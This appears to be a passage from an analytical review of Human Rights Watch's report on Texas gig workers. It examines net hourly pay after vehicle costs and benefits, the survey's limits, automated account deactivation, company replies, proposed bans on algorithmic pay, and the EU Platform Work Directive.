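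The average worker received $16.90 an hour, including tips. The hours include time spent waiting for a job, which took up about 40% of working time and which the apps do not normally pay for. The researchers deducted $9.37 for the car, using the tax authority's standard rate of 62.5 cents a mile for about 15 miles per hour of work. This left $7.53. They then deducted $2.41 for benefits that an employer would typically provide, such as pension contributions and health insurance, leaving $5.12.

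Human Rights Watch compared the $5.12 with the federal minimum wage of $7.25 and concluded that these workers earned nearly 30% less. The comparison is harsher than it needs to be. Some of the benefits in the last deduction are voluntary, and many employees on the minimum wage do not receive them. An employer must pay Social Security and Medicare taxes of 7.65%, and deducting only those would leave about $6.95. The average worker in the survey would still be below the minimum wage, but by 30 cents instead of more than two dollars. (The study is also inconsistent about whether $5.12 is a median or an average.)

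The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers said their results could not be generalised to all platform workers in Texas, and they could not verify the pay that workers reported. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. Larger studies elsewhere also found that expenses took much of workers' pay, but they found higher earnings. In Minnesota, where the state surveyed 1,827 drivers, expenses reduced pay from $30.27 to $14.48 an hour, which was still above the state's minimum wage. The Texas survey is best read as good evidence that expenses and waiting time substantially reduce workers' hourly earnings, and as weaker evidence for any exact wage.

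#### Losing access to the app

Companies can also suspend or dismiss workers by closing their accounts, a largely automated process known as deactivation. Forty of the 127 people in the survey said this had happened to them, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them. Shipt warned Sandra C., in Austin, that more than 10% of her deliveries were late, although her records showed one late delivery in over 60. She took the online course that Shipt required, but Shipt then closed her account for not taking it. She had to repeat the course twice to get the account back, and estimated that she had lost hundreds of dollars.

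#### What the companies said

The researchers wrote to all seven companies in March 2022 and asked for figures on pay, expenses and the effects of ratings. Amazon and Lyft replied, but neither supplied the data. When the researchers wrote again in March 2025, Lyft answered that app-based work offers "uniquely flexible work opportunities" to people whose commitments do not fit a nine-to-five job. Amazon met with them and later wrote that it does not use automated technology to dismiss Flex drivers and that "there is always a human involved." The other five did not reply.

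Lyft's point about flexibility has some support. In a national Pew Research Center survey, 49% of current or recent platform workers said controlling their own schedule was a major reason for doing the work. Human Rights Watch did not ask its respondents why they chose platform work. But flexible hours do not require secret pay formulas, as Amazon Flex's hourly rate shows.

#### Three proposed bans

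Like the response to Google, *The Gig Trap* proposes bans. Human Rights Watch wanted the United States to prohibit pay that an algorithm adjusts from job to job, the use of customer ratings to assign work, and deactivation without human involvement. For less dangerous systems, it recommended impact assessments, audits and a right to challenge decisions.

The ban on variable pay is the most contentious of these, because a company could argue that nobody will take an inconvenient trip without higher pay. A milder remedy would be to make companies publish their pay formulas. Veena Dubal, a law professor quoted in the study, thinks this would achieve little, since the software changes much faster than a worker can request information and go to court. An outdated formula does not help a driver negotiate current pay. Her objection is strong, but a ban would still have to allow simple, published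 supplements, such as a fixed extra payment at night.

The European Union has adopted part of this programme. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive requires human oversight of dismissals and presumes that platform workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise. Companies must also tell workers how they use automation to manage them, but the directive does not ban variable pay. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.
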